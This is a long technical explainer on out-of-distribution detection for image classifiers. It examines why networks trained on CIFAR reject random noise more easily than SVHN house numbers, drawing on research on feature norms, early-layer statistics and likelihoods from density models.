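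Noise itself produced another exception in a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. The network had smaller activations on blurred faces, as expected, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, made the activations larger and moved the predictions away from the OCS. The network also predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues guess that it may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

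If the guess is right, the same noise could leave one network unsure and make another confident, depending on the features each has learned to detect. That would help explain why some classifiers accept noise that others reject. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when, or how far, a network will revert to the OCS.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network arbitrarily confident. This seems to contradict the account given here.

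The proof relies on the shape of these networks. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. Multiplying an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ traces a straight line outwards from the origin. Beyond some point, this line stays in a single region, where the logits are

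$$l_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k$$

As $\alpha$ increases, the logit of the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ grows without limit relative to every other class's logit. If its lead over each of nine other classes grows by 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$, then at $\alpha=20$ the lead is 10, ignoring the constants, and the MSP is 0.9996. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues think is very likely to hold in a normally trained network. A fixed softmax temperature doesn't help, because it only divides the growing lead by a constant.

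Both results can hold because they concern images that are far from the training data in different ways. Scaling an image up makes its signal large compared with the network's biases. According to Kang and colleagues, when the pattern changes but the pixel values stay at an ordinary size, the signal becomes small compared with the biases.

Pearce and colleagues argue that the theorem matters little for images because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues also say that it does not directly apply to a bounded range. Uniform noise can barely be scaled up before it leaves that range. The largest of 3,072 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 0.9997 on average, so multiplying the image by even 1.001 will usually push a value out of range.

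Hein and colleagues scaled uniform noise images and looked for the smallest factor at which an ordinary classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they clipped the scaled images back to the valid range of 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 classifier still gave 99.9% of them a top probability above 95%, and the other three classifiers did so for at least 98.7%.

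At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets every original value above 0.123 in these images to 1. About 88% of the values are then at the maximum, and about two-thirds of the pixels are pure white, with coloured specks in between. The factor came from a search for one that would make the classifier confident, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary test noise gets a high score.

Limiting pixel values to a fixed range stops the theorem from guaranteeing high confidence on an image, but it is not enough to keep confidence low. It also can't explain why classifiers reject noise more easily than SVHN, since both have pixel values in the same range.

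### When an unfamiliar image has familiar features

Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter that keeps the features useful for its task and discards the rest. To test this on noise, they trained a small classifier on black-and-white MNIST digits shrunk to 9 by 9 pixels and gave it $2^{27}$ random patterns, about 134 million. The patterns it classified most confidently contained rough traces of digits.

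In another experiment, they trained classifiers with different numbers of convolutional layers on either MNIST or Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and used the other set as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Deeper networks separated the two sets much better, even when the extra layers no longer improved accuracy. This fits the idea that the signal from unfamiliar images weakens from layer to layer.

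In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer named a related idea the familiarity hypothesis. It holds that detectors of this kind flag an OOD image because it lacks familiar features, not because the network has recognised something new in it. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) classes the MSP as a familiarity-based score. If the hypothesis is right, the detector will accept an image of an unknown object whenever the image contains enough features that the classifier already uses.

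Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier on three classes of Fashion MNIST and showed it handwritten digits. When ankle boots were among the three classes, it consistently classified the digits as boots. The four digits they display all have a top probability of 1.0 and feature norms from 5.6 to 11.8, about the same as the 5.9 to 11.3 of the clothing images shown beside them. The digits' features had not shrunk, so neither the MSP nor the feature norm could have picked these digits out.

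Random pixels are much less likely than house numbers to produce a coherent set of familiar features. House numbers have edges, strokes and smooth backgrounds, and share some image statistics with CIFAR photographs, so they may activate more of the features the classifier has learned.

### Feature norms for SVHN and for noise

Pearce and colleagues measured how well the feature norm alone separates SVHN from the training classes. They used ResNet-18 classifiers and averaged the AUROC over five training runs:

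| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.0% | 77.2% |
| Feature norm | 83.6% | 73.2% |
| Cosine of the angle to the closest class weight vector | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| Estimated density of the features | 88.2% | 84.7% |

SVHN images also tend to have shorter feature vectors than CIFAR photographs. Shorter vectors can therefore explain why noise is easier to reject than SVHN only if the vectors for noise are even shorter or more consistently short.

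Pearce and colleagues also estimate how much two causes contribute to detection failures. They attribute the AUROC gained by switching from a softmax score to a density estimate to flaws in how the softmax layer assigns confidence, and the remaining gap to 100% to feature overlap, meaning that OOD and training images end up with the same features. For the CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN, the softmax accounts for 1.2 points and overlap for 11.8. A poor density estimate would make overlap look more important than it is, but the difference is large enough that overlap is probably still the bigger problem.

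These norm measurements don't include noise. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) tests a CIFAR-10 classifier on both Gaussian noise and SVHN and reports that longer feature vectors go with larger logits and higher class probabilities. It gives detection results for the two sets but not their average norms. Its detector models the density of the feature vectors, and scaling them all to the same length strongly improved its results on SVHN. The direction of the vectors must therefore carry useful information about house numbers, and differences in length can obscure that information.

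OOD features may not be shorter in general. Müller and Hein (2025) argue in *Mahalanobis++* that the pattern does not hold for all models, and that earlier evidence for it came mostly from simple networks trained for a long time. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) also give reason for caution, although they compared average activations with their spread rather than measuring feature norms.

Müller and Hein report short features for some synthetic images. Black or single-colour images contain little variation, so they often cause small activations throughout a network. This explanation doesn't easily apply to images of random pixels, which vary a great deal from one pixel to the next. For those images, the weak overlap between activations and weights has to explain the classifier's uncertainty.

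Short features can also make a detector accept an image. In many of the ImageNet models that Müller and Hein studied, the Mahalanobis score rises as features get shorter, whereas the MSP falls. They tested three of these models on 17 simple synthetic image types, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The standard Mahalanobis score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests on the three models, but none after they scaled all feature vectors to length 1. This is fairly direct evidence that feature length caused the failures. It also means that short features lead to rejection only if the detector's score falls as features get shorter.

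Hein and colleagues come closest to directly comparing SVHN and noise in the same network. They report the average probability each classifier gave its top class. For their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on SVHN and 0.825 on noise. For their CIFAR-100 classifier, the corresponding averages were 0.751, 0.570 and 0.614. Both classifiers were slightly more confident about noise than about house numbers, but the researchers had blurred this noise and stretched its contrast, so neighbouring pixels were similar, unlike in the usual test noise.

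Unblurred Gaussian noise raises a similar difficulty, because shrinking features can't explain Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 results. Their classifier was more confident on average about the noise than about scenes, yet the noise was easier to reject. Part of the reason may be that noise images are all much alike. Each contains thousands of independent random values, so their overall statistics are nearly the same, and the network may give them all similar scores. Photographs vary much more, and a few that happen to contain familiar features can score very high.

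## What do SVHN images share with the training images that noise lacks?

SVHN photographs of house numbers can resemble the training photographs in two ways. First, they share local structure that the first layers of a network respond to, such as smooth areas, edges and neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Second, their strokes, curves and backgrounds may partly match the cues a classifier uses to tell classes apart, such as birds and trucks. Noise has little of either kind of resemblance, so it is easy to confuse the two as explanations for why classifiers reject noise more easily.

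If local structure is enough to explain the gap between noise and SVHN, a detector trained without class labels should also reject noise more easily than photographs. If class evidence matters, some house numbers should score high because the network treats them as members of particular classes.

### Neighbouring pixels in photographs and in noise

In uniform noise, each value is independent of its neighbours. The average difference between two values is

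$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 |u-v|\,du\,dv = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so neighbouring pixels differ by a third of the full range, and so do pixels at opposite corners. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same surface. They usually differ much less than that, and less than distant pixels do.

Averaging independent values also cancels out much of their variation. A single value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.289, and averaging $n$ of them divides this by $\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation falls to 0.058 for the average of a 5 by 5 patch in one colour, and to 0.005 for the average of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image. About 95% of uniform noise images have an average brightness between 0.49 and 0.51, whereas photographs can be mostly dark or mostly bright.

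A simple edge filter in a network's early layers might take the average of the right column of a 3 by 3 patch and subtract the average of the left column. At a boundary between a dark area at 0.2 and a bright area at 0.8, its output is 0.6. In one colour channel of a uniform noise image, about 0.8% of patches give an output at least that strong in either direction, or seven or eight of the 900 possible patches. Noise contains these scattered fragments of edges but practically no long outlines. A filter that compares the averages of the two halves of an 8 by 8 patch would almost never give such an output, because 0.6 is then more than eight standard deviations from the mean.

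Natural images and noise also differ in their frequency spectrum, which shows how much of an image's variation is coarse and how much is fine. Noise drawn independently at each pixel has, on average, equal power at all frequencies. In natural photographs, power typically falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. At that rate, in an image 32 pixels wide, the finest octave (8 to 16 cycles per image) contains about a quarter of the power between 1 and 16 cycles, compared with about three-quarters for noise.

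The figures for noise follow from its definition. SVHN is very likely closer to CIFAR-10 than noise is on all of these measures. But many house-number crops show little besides a few strokes on a plain wall, so they could easily be smoother than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

### How a classifier weighs evidence

Class evidence depends on what an ordinary classifier learns to estimate. Bitterwolf and colleagues separate two quantities: $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that an image $x$ is in-distribution, and $p(k\mid x,i)$, the probability of class $k$ if it is. If a classifier had an extra class for OOD images and learned it perfectly, its probability for class $k$ would be

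$$p(k\mid x) = p(i\mid x)\;p(k\mid x,i)$$

An ordinary classifier trains only on in-distribution images, so nothing in its training requires it to learn the factor $p(i\mid x)$. An image of a house number could have a $p(i\mid x)$ of 0.001, and the classifier could still assign a probability of 0.9 to one of the ten classes.

A made-up cue shows how this can happen. Suppose that a certain curved stroke appears in one of every 1,000 bird photographs and in one of every 100,000 photographs of each of the other nine classes. With equally common classes, the probability of "bird" given that stroke alone is

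$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 9\times 0.00001} \approx 0.92$$

The stroke appears in only 0.1% of bird photographs, but it is strong evidence for "bird" because it is even rarer in the other classes. The missing wings and beak don't necessarily lower the probability of "bird" much, because softmax compares the classes only with each other, and a house number also lacks the wheels, hooves and hull that would be evidence for other classes.

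This argument explains how a house number could get a high score, but it doesn't show that SVHN images contain such cues for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The edge calculation suggests that random pixels are less likely to form a long stroke, but a network can also learn cues much smaller than a stroke.

### Detectors trained without class labels

Local structure can make noise easier to reject than photographs even when a detector doesn't use classes. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested two such detectors on CIFAR-10. The first uses an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct the training images, and rejects images that it reconstructs poorly. The second, Deep-SVDD, draws a sphere around the training images' features, taken from a network pretrained as an autoencoder, and rejects images whose features fall outside it.

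The table shows what share of 1,000 OOD images from each set the detectors accepted at the 95% setting. VOC12 contains photographs of everyday objects. Song and colleagues chose OOD images whose labels don't occur in CIFAR-10. The table includes ODIN, which does use a classifier, for comparison.

| OOD set | Autoencoder | Deep-SVDD | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
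| Uniform noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.1% |
| MNIST | 0.0% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet | 53.5% | 58.6% | 24.7% |
| VOC12 | 56.1% | 51.6% | 17.8% |
| Photographs from the internet | 93.6% | 97.9% | 30.3% |

The autoencoder rejected all the noise but accepted more than half of each photographic set. It accepted the internet photographs almost as often as CIFAR-10 images. Class evidence can't explain this difference between noise and photographs, because neither the autoencoder nor Deep-SVDD has classes. ODIN accepted far fewer photographs, so a classifier's output helps reject them.

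The experiment did not include SVHN, and having edges and smooth areas does not guarantee that the autoencoder will accept an image. It rejected every MNIST digit, presumably because white strokes on black are too unlike CIFAR-10 images in other ways.

### Blurring, cropping and adding noise

Changing an image's local structure without changing what it shows would separate the explanations more directly. Song and colleagues applied 22 kinds of corruption, including blurring, to the OOD images. Blurring raised the Mahalanobis detector's acceptance rate about fivefold, from 10.8% to roughly a half on VOC12 and from 7.3% to roughly a third on ImageNet, although they had expected corrupted images to be easier to reject.

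The blurred photographs showed the same objects as the originals, so the detector probably rejected many of the originals because of their fine detail. But geometric corruptions raised acceptance rates by a similar amount, so lost detail may not be the only cause. On MNIST and the internet photographs, both kinds of corruption slightly lowered the acceptance rate.

Smoothing noise also makes it more like a photograph, because neighbouring pixels become more similar. If each value in a uniform noise image is replaced with the average of the 5 by 5 patch around it, neighbouring averages share 20 of their 25 values. The typical difference between neighbours falls from 0.33 to about 0.03, though the image also loses most of its contrast. Local structure would explain why Hein and colleagues found slightly higher confidence on blurred, high-contrast noise than on SVHN, but they did not report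 the same classifiers' confidence on unblurred noise.

Adding noise to a photograph, as Kang and colleagues did, can't separate the explanations, because it destroys both fine local structure and evidence for the class. Comparing cropped with resized photographs has a similar problem. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) found cropped OOD photographs easier to detect than resized ones with a CIFAR-10 classifier, and attributes this to cropping, which disrupts familiar global structure. But shrinking a large photograph also packs more detail into each pixel, so the two versions differ in local structure too. The same paper treats noise as less familiar to an MNIST classifier than handwritten characters, but these also differ in both local structure and class evidence.

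Scrambling the images would be a cleaner test. Rearranging large patches of a house number would break up the digit but keep most of the local structure, while rearranging individual pixels would keep only the colours. If the MSP stayed high when patches were rearranged but fell when pixels were, local structure would be the better explanation.

### SVHN in the early layers

Although SVHN shares more local structure with CIFAR-10 than noise does, a detector can separate the two sets using a network's earlier layers. In 2019, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, averaged the size of each channel's activations over the whole image:

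$$q_k = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\sum_{j=1}^{h} |f_{ijk}|$$

A channel is the output of one filter at every position, and $f_{ijk}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. Averaging each channel over all positions keeps how strongly its filter responds but discards where it responds. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single group of examples, then learns the normal range of these averages from the training images alone.

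The table shows the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% setting. Each cell gives the MSP result first, then the early-layer result, without the optional pixel shift that Abdelzad and colleagues tested.

| Classifier | SVHN | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 28.4 / 8.5 | 20.6 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 21.2 / 4.4 | 38.2 / 0.0 | 18.7 / 0.0 |
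| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 65.5 / 22.2 | 94.9 / 0.0 | 96.5 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 | 58.1 / 12.2 | 68.5 / 0.0 | 47.7 / 0.0 |

With ResNet-44, the early-layer detector accepted 4.4% of SVHN images. It would have accepted about 95% if SVHN and CIFAR-10 produced the same pattern of average filter responses. SVHN must therefore differ from CIFAR-10 in fairly simple statistics, which need not involve the digit's shape or identity.

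Noise is easier to reject than SVHN in all eight comparisons with the early-layer detector, but in only four of the eight with the MSP. Shared local structure can therefore explain why noise is easy to separate from photographs inside a network, but it can't by itself explain the mixed results with the MSP.

Abdelzad and colleagues chose the layer by testing each one on OOD photographs, so their method had some information about OOD data. But for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the best layer was the same whether they used SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN or iSUN. They suggest that later layers specialise in separating the classes while earlier ones keep more general information about the dataset. "Early" is a loose description, since the chosen layer was the second convolutional layer in the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 but the thirteenth residual layer in the ResNet, which may be closer to the middle.

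### Combining several layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the Mahalanobis score at several layers of a network and add up the results, with a weight for each layer. They also use a pixel shift like ODIN's, in the direction that raises the Mahalanobis score. For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, these are the shares of SVHN images accepted:

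| Score | Without pixel shift | With pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | – |
| ODIN | – | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 45.5% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 8.6% | 3.6% |

Using several layers removes most of the errors that the last layer makes on its own. But the pixel shift also removes most of them without using earlier layers, so the last layer's features must still contain much information about SVHN. Lee and colleagues give Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, but not SVHN, as examples of datasets where lower layers do better than the last one.

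The layer weights come from a logistic regression fitted to validation images. Abdelzad and colleagues object that each OOD set requires a new regression fitted with OOD images. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested the method on Tiny ImageNet with a CIFAR-100 DenseNet. The AUROC was 97.4% in the ordinary test but 71.9% when the detector had not been fitted with Tiny ImageNet images. Low-level differences from the training images evidently vary between OOD sets, so weights fitted for one set may not work well for another.

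Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, avoid this kind of fitting. Their method records which filters in a layer respond strongly to the same image. If $F_l$ has one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

$$G_l = F_lF_l^\top$$

Each entry in a Gram matrix is the sum of the products of two channels' activations at each position. For channels with activations (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 1), the entry is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Reordering the positions the same way in both channels doesn't change this sum, so the matrix describes texture more than layout. Sastry and Oore also compute versions that emphasise the strongest activations.

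For each class, the method records the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class. A test image gets a penalty for each value outside the range for its predicted class. The method rejects a house number that the network labels "bird" if its filter responses are too unlike those of birds.

With a CIFAR-10 ResNet, this detector accepted only 2.4% of SVHN images, compared with 49.5% for the MSP. The lower layers were much more informative than the higher ones in every combination of network and dataset that Sastry and Oore tried. The correlations between filters were unnecessary for SVHN, since using only the diagonal of the matrix, which measures each filter's response on its own, reduced the share accepted to 2.2%.

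With the MSP baseline, CIFAR-10 ResNets accepted 21.2%, 49.5% and 67.5% of SVHN images in the three papers, so the size of an improvement over MSP depends heavily on the network. The detectors that use earlier layers all accepted less than 10% on CIFAR-10.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Near OOD images provide a useful contrast because most of the low-level difference is missing. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of small web images, so their photographs have similar colours and fine detail. The Gram-matrix detector does much worse on this pair. These are the shares of OOD images it accepted:

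| Training set | OOD set | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 89.5% |

Random guessing would accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so the CIFAR-100 networks are only slightly better than chance at rejecting them. Sastry and Oore tried 12 variants of the detector, and even the best one for the CIFAR-10 ResNet accepted 57.5% of CIFAR-100 images.

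The Gram-matrix detector's AUROC was 99.5% on SVHN and 79.0% on CIFAR-100, a gap of 20.5 points. For the MSP, the gap was only 3.9 points in the 2018 Outlier Exposure baseline. The experiments used different networks, but the comparison suggests that the MSP makes little use of the simple differences between SVHN and the training images.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also treats these as separate problems, labeling SVHN a domain shift, CIFAR-100 a semantic shift and Gaussian noise an extreme shift. These labels describe the tests better than a single scale from near to far, though SVHN also has different classes from CIFAR-10.

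### Which layers help in newer work

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports using intermediate layers but gives no single rule for choosing them. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes early layers, which respond to edges and simple texture, as good candidates for detecting changes in an image's appearance. It also found layers that separated OOD images well but gave them lower energy than in-distribution images. At such a layer, a detector that treats low energy as familiar would accept the OOD images. Abdelzad and colleagues' method is less affected because it checks for departures from the training images in any direction.

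*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that the best combinations of layers are fairly consistent for one training dataset but differ greatly between datasets. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found a similar difference between types of medical images in models that link images with text. Early layers worked best for microscope images of tissue, where fine texture matters, and middle layers worked better for brain scans, where the anatomy is more regular.

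Given these results, early layers are unlikely to be the ones best suited to detecting unfamiliar images in general. They work well for detecting SVHN with CIFAR classifiers because SVHN happens to differ from CIFAR in properties that those layers preserve.

### How the output score discards the difference

The last hidden layer still contains some information about SVHN that is lost when the network computes its class probabilities. The ResNet that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied has 512 features and ten classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, and ten logits have nine independent differences. Because the last layer is linear, at most nine directions in the 512-dimensional feature space can affect the probabilities. A change in any of the other 503 directions leaves the MSP the same.

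Kamoi and Kobayashi sorted the directions by how much the CIFAR-10 training features vary along them. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance from selected directions only:

$$\Delta_S^2 = \sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is how far an image's features lie from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. Dividing by the variance means that even a small departure can add a lot to the sum in directions where the training features hardly vary. A departure of 0.1 adds 100 if the variance is 0.0001, whereas a departure of 1 adds only 1 if the variance is 1.

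They compared how well two groups of directions classify CIFAR-10 and how well they detect SVHN:

| Directions | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.1% |
| All | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The first nine directions account for about 70% of the variance and contain nearly all the information needed to tell the classes apart. Directions 10 to 512 are almost useless for classification, but they detect SVHN better than the first nine and slightly better than the full set. The first nine may not be exactly the nine directions that determine the MSP, because Kamoi and Kobayashi chose that cut-off arbitrarily, but their high classification accuracy suggests a large overlap.

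This is the clearest measured evidence that features irrelevant to the classes can be used to detect SVHN images, but it doesn't show what those features represent. They could include simple texture left over from the early layers, or something more complex that doesn't help distinguish the ten classes.

The class scores can also help detect SVHN. ODIN, which uses the network's output, accepted only 13.5% of SVHN images in Lee and colleagues' test, although its settings were tuned with OOD images. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that ODIN and a Mahalanobis score complement each other. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ODIN had an AUROC of 95.5% on SVHN, a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores classes had 97.7%, and the two combined had 99.4%.

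*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related explanation called the attenuation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, training gives small last-layer weights to features that contribute little to separating the known classes, and those weights also suppress information that could distinguish known classes from unknown ones. The paper's detector compares the features before and after multiplication by the weights, and removing either version made it worse. This supports the idea that the last layer discards useful information, though the experiment tested unknown classes in general rather than SVHN and noise.

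### Which classes house numbers resemble

There is much less evidence that house numbers contain cues for particular classes. Pearce and colleagues' clothing classifier labelled some MNIST digits as ankle boots, which shows that such confusions can happen, but with simpler images and a different set of classes.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) examined the mistakes of a detector that applied the Mahalanobis score to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer was trained to classify CIFAR-100 images. The paper took the SVHN images with the smallest Mahalanobis distances, found the CIFAR-100 images with the most similar features, and described the resulting mistakes as "very plausible to a human". This fits the class-evidence explanation, but the few worst mistakes may not be typical of the SVHN images that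 a detector accepts.

When the same exercise used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the closest images included some with wrong labels, such as a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Fox and kangaroo are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept these images, whereas a house number can only partly resemble a training class.

CIFAR-100 classifiers also tend to accept more SVHN images than CIFAR-10 classifiers. A stroke or background has more chances to match one of a hundred classes than one of ten. But Hein and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 classifiers also make more errors on their own test images, so the scores of in-distribution and OOD images are more likely to overlap. A lower acceptance threshold could therefore explain some or all of the difference.

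Counting how often a network assigns house numbers to each CIFAR-10 class would provide some evidence, but one class could dominate the count because the constants in a network's layers can favour it for many unfamiliar images, whatever they contain. A stronger test would cover the digit with the colour of its background and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If it fell sharply for the digit but not for an equally large patch of wall, the digit's strokes would be providing the evidence for that class. This has not yet been shown for CIFAR-10 classifiers, so class evidence is only a plausible explanation for their high scores on SVHN.

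## Do models of image density also accept SVHN and reject noise?

A density model learns how probable whole images are, while a classifier learns only to tell classes apart. Density models use no class labels, so a house number can't score well with them by resembling a bird. One might expect a density model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles to reject house numbers, because its training images contain almost none. In 1994, the machine-learning researcher Christopher Bishop suggested estimating how probable an input is and making no prediction if the estimate is too low.

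### Likelihoods on SVHN and noise

The safeguard fails on SVHN. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a flow, which converts an image $x$ into an equally long vector $f(x)$ through reversible steps. Training makes these vectors resemble draws from a normal distribution $p_z$, and the image's log-likelihood is

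$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space around the image. Papers usually divide the negative base-2 logarithm by the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10) to get bits per value. Fewer bits mean a more probable image.

| Images | Average bits per value |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.589 |
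| SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| Random values | 15.773 |

An average SVHN image needs about 3,300 fewer bits than an average CIFAR-10 test image. Most of this advantage came from the second term, but SVHN still had an advantage in a version of Glow where that term is the same for every image. The advantage was present throughout training, and averaging five models didn't remove it. Two other kinds of density model also assigned SVHN higher likelihood: a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN instead, CIFAR-10 got the lower likelihood, as it should.

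Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on SVHN and several kinds of noise. FPR95 again counts rejected CIFAR-10 images.

| OOD set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Blobs | 93.2 | 17.2 |
| LSUN | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| Places365 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Textures | 69.4 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4 | 96.1 |
| Rademacher noise | 44.2 | 61.4 |
| SVHN | 15.8 | 98.8 |

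The gap between Gaussian noise and SVHN is about as wide as it can be. PixelCNN++ assigns a higher probability to the SVHN image than to the CIFAR-10 image in 84% of pairs. But Rademacher noise also tends to get a slightly higher probability than CIFAR-10, so these models don't reject all noise.

### A Gaussian example

A much simpler density model behaves in the same way. Suppose that the model is a standard normal distribution in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, so that

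$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}$$

If the data have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension, the average of $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is $d\sigma^2$. Their average log-likelihood therefore differs from that of the model's own samples by

$$\frac{d\,(1-\sigma^2)}{2}$$

This is +1,152 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for $\sigma = 0.5$ and −4,608 nats for $\sigma = 2$. The log-likelihood of the model's own samples has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so a likelihood threshold would accept practically all of the narrow data and reject practically all of the wide data, although neither comes from the model's distribution.

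The model almost never generates anything like the narrow data, even though it assigns them a higher density than its own samples. Its samples lie about 55 units from the centre, and the narrow data lie about 28 units away. Halving the distance raises the density by a factor of $e^{1152}$ but shrinks the volume of a thin shell by a factor of about $e^{2129}$, so almost no samples land that close to the centre.

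### Lower variance

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the SVHN result in a similar way. They approximate the log-likelihood around an average image $x_0$, which they assume is the same for both datasets. The expected advantage of an OOD set with covariance $\Sigma_q$ over training data with covariance $\Sigma_{p^*}$ is then roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

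When the second term of Glow's log-likelihood is held constant, the log-likelihood curves downwards around $x_0$ whatever the network's weights, so less varied images get higher likelihoods. The variances of all 1,024 pixels sum to 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three colour channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's. The paper describes this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Lowering the contrast of images from either set also raised their likelihood.

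The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge. The average images differ by up to almost 38 brightness levels out of 256 at some positions, and the final calculation ignores correlations between pixels. The approximation still correctly gives uniform noise a lower density than CIFAR-10, because the noise has a variance of 1/12 at each of 1,024 pixels, which adds up to 85.3 per channel.

But variance can't be the whole explanation. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested uniform noise and images of a single random colour. Each pixel has the same mean and variance in both sets. Yet a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.25 bits per value on the single-colour images and 8.22 on the noise, the lowest and highest of all the sets tested. The two sets differ only in how pixels vary together,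 which the variance calculation leaves out.

### Image complexity

Serrà and colleagues propose that density models assign higher likelihood to simpler images. In one experiment, they divided images of uniform noise into blocks and replaced each block with its average colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. Either simplicity or lower variance could explain this result, since averaging 2 by 2 blocks also cuts the variance of the pixel values to a quarter.

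Their compression results are more persuasive. They compressed each image with a standard lossless format and found correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 between the compressed size and the likelihoods of models trained on CIFAR-10. Using PNG file size as the OOD score gives an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN and 100% on noise, compared with 8.3% and 100% for Glow's likelihood. The two scores differ more on other datasets (36% against 61% on traffic signs), but PNG compression reproduces the contrast between SVHN and noise without training on CIFAR-10.

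Information theory explains why complexity has such a large effect. The average number of bits a model $p$ needs for images from a source $q$ is

$$H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is the smallest average that any model could reach on those images, and the second part is the amount added by using a model that doesn't match them. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on a 2022 entropy-based analysis of this kind by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. In the Gaussian example, the narrow data have 2,129 nats less entropy than the model's own samples, and the mismatch adds only 977, so their average is 1,152 nats lower than that of the samples.

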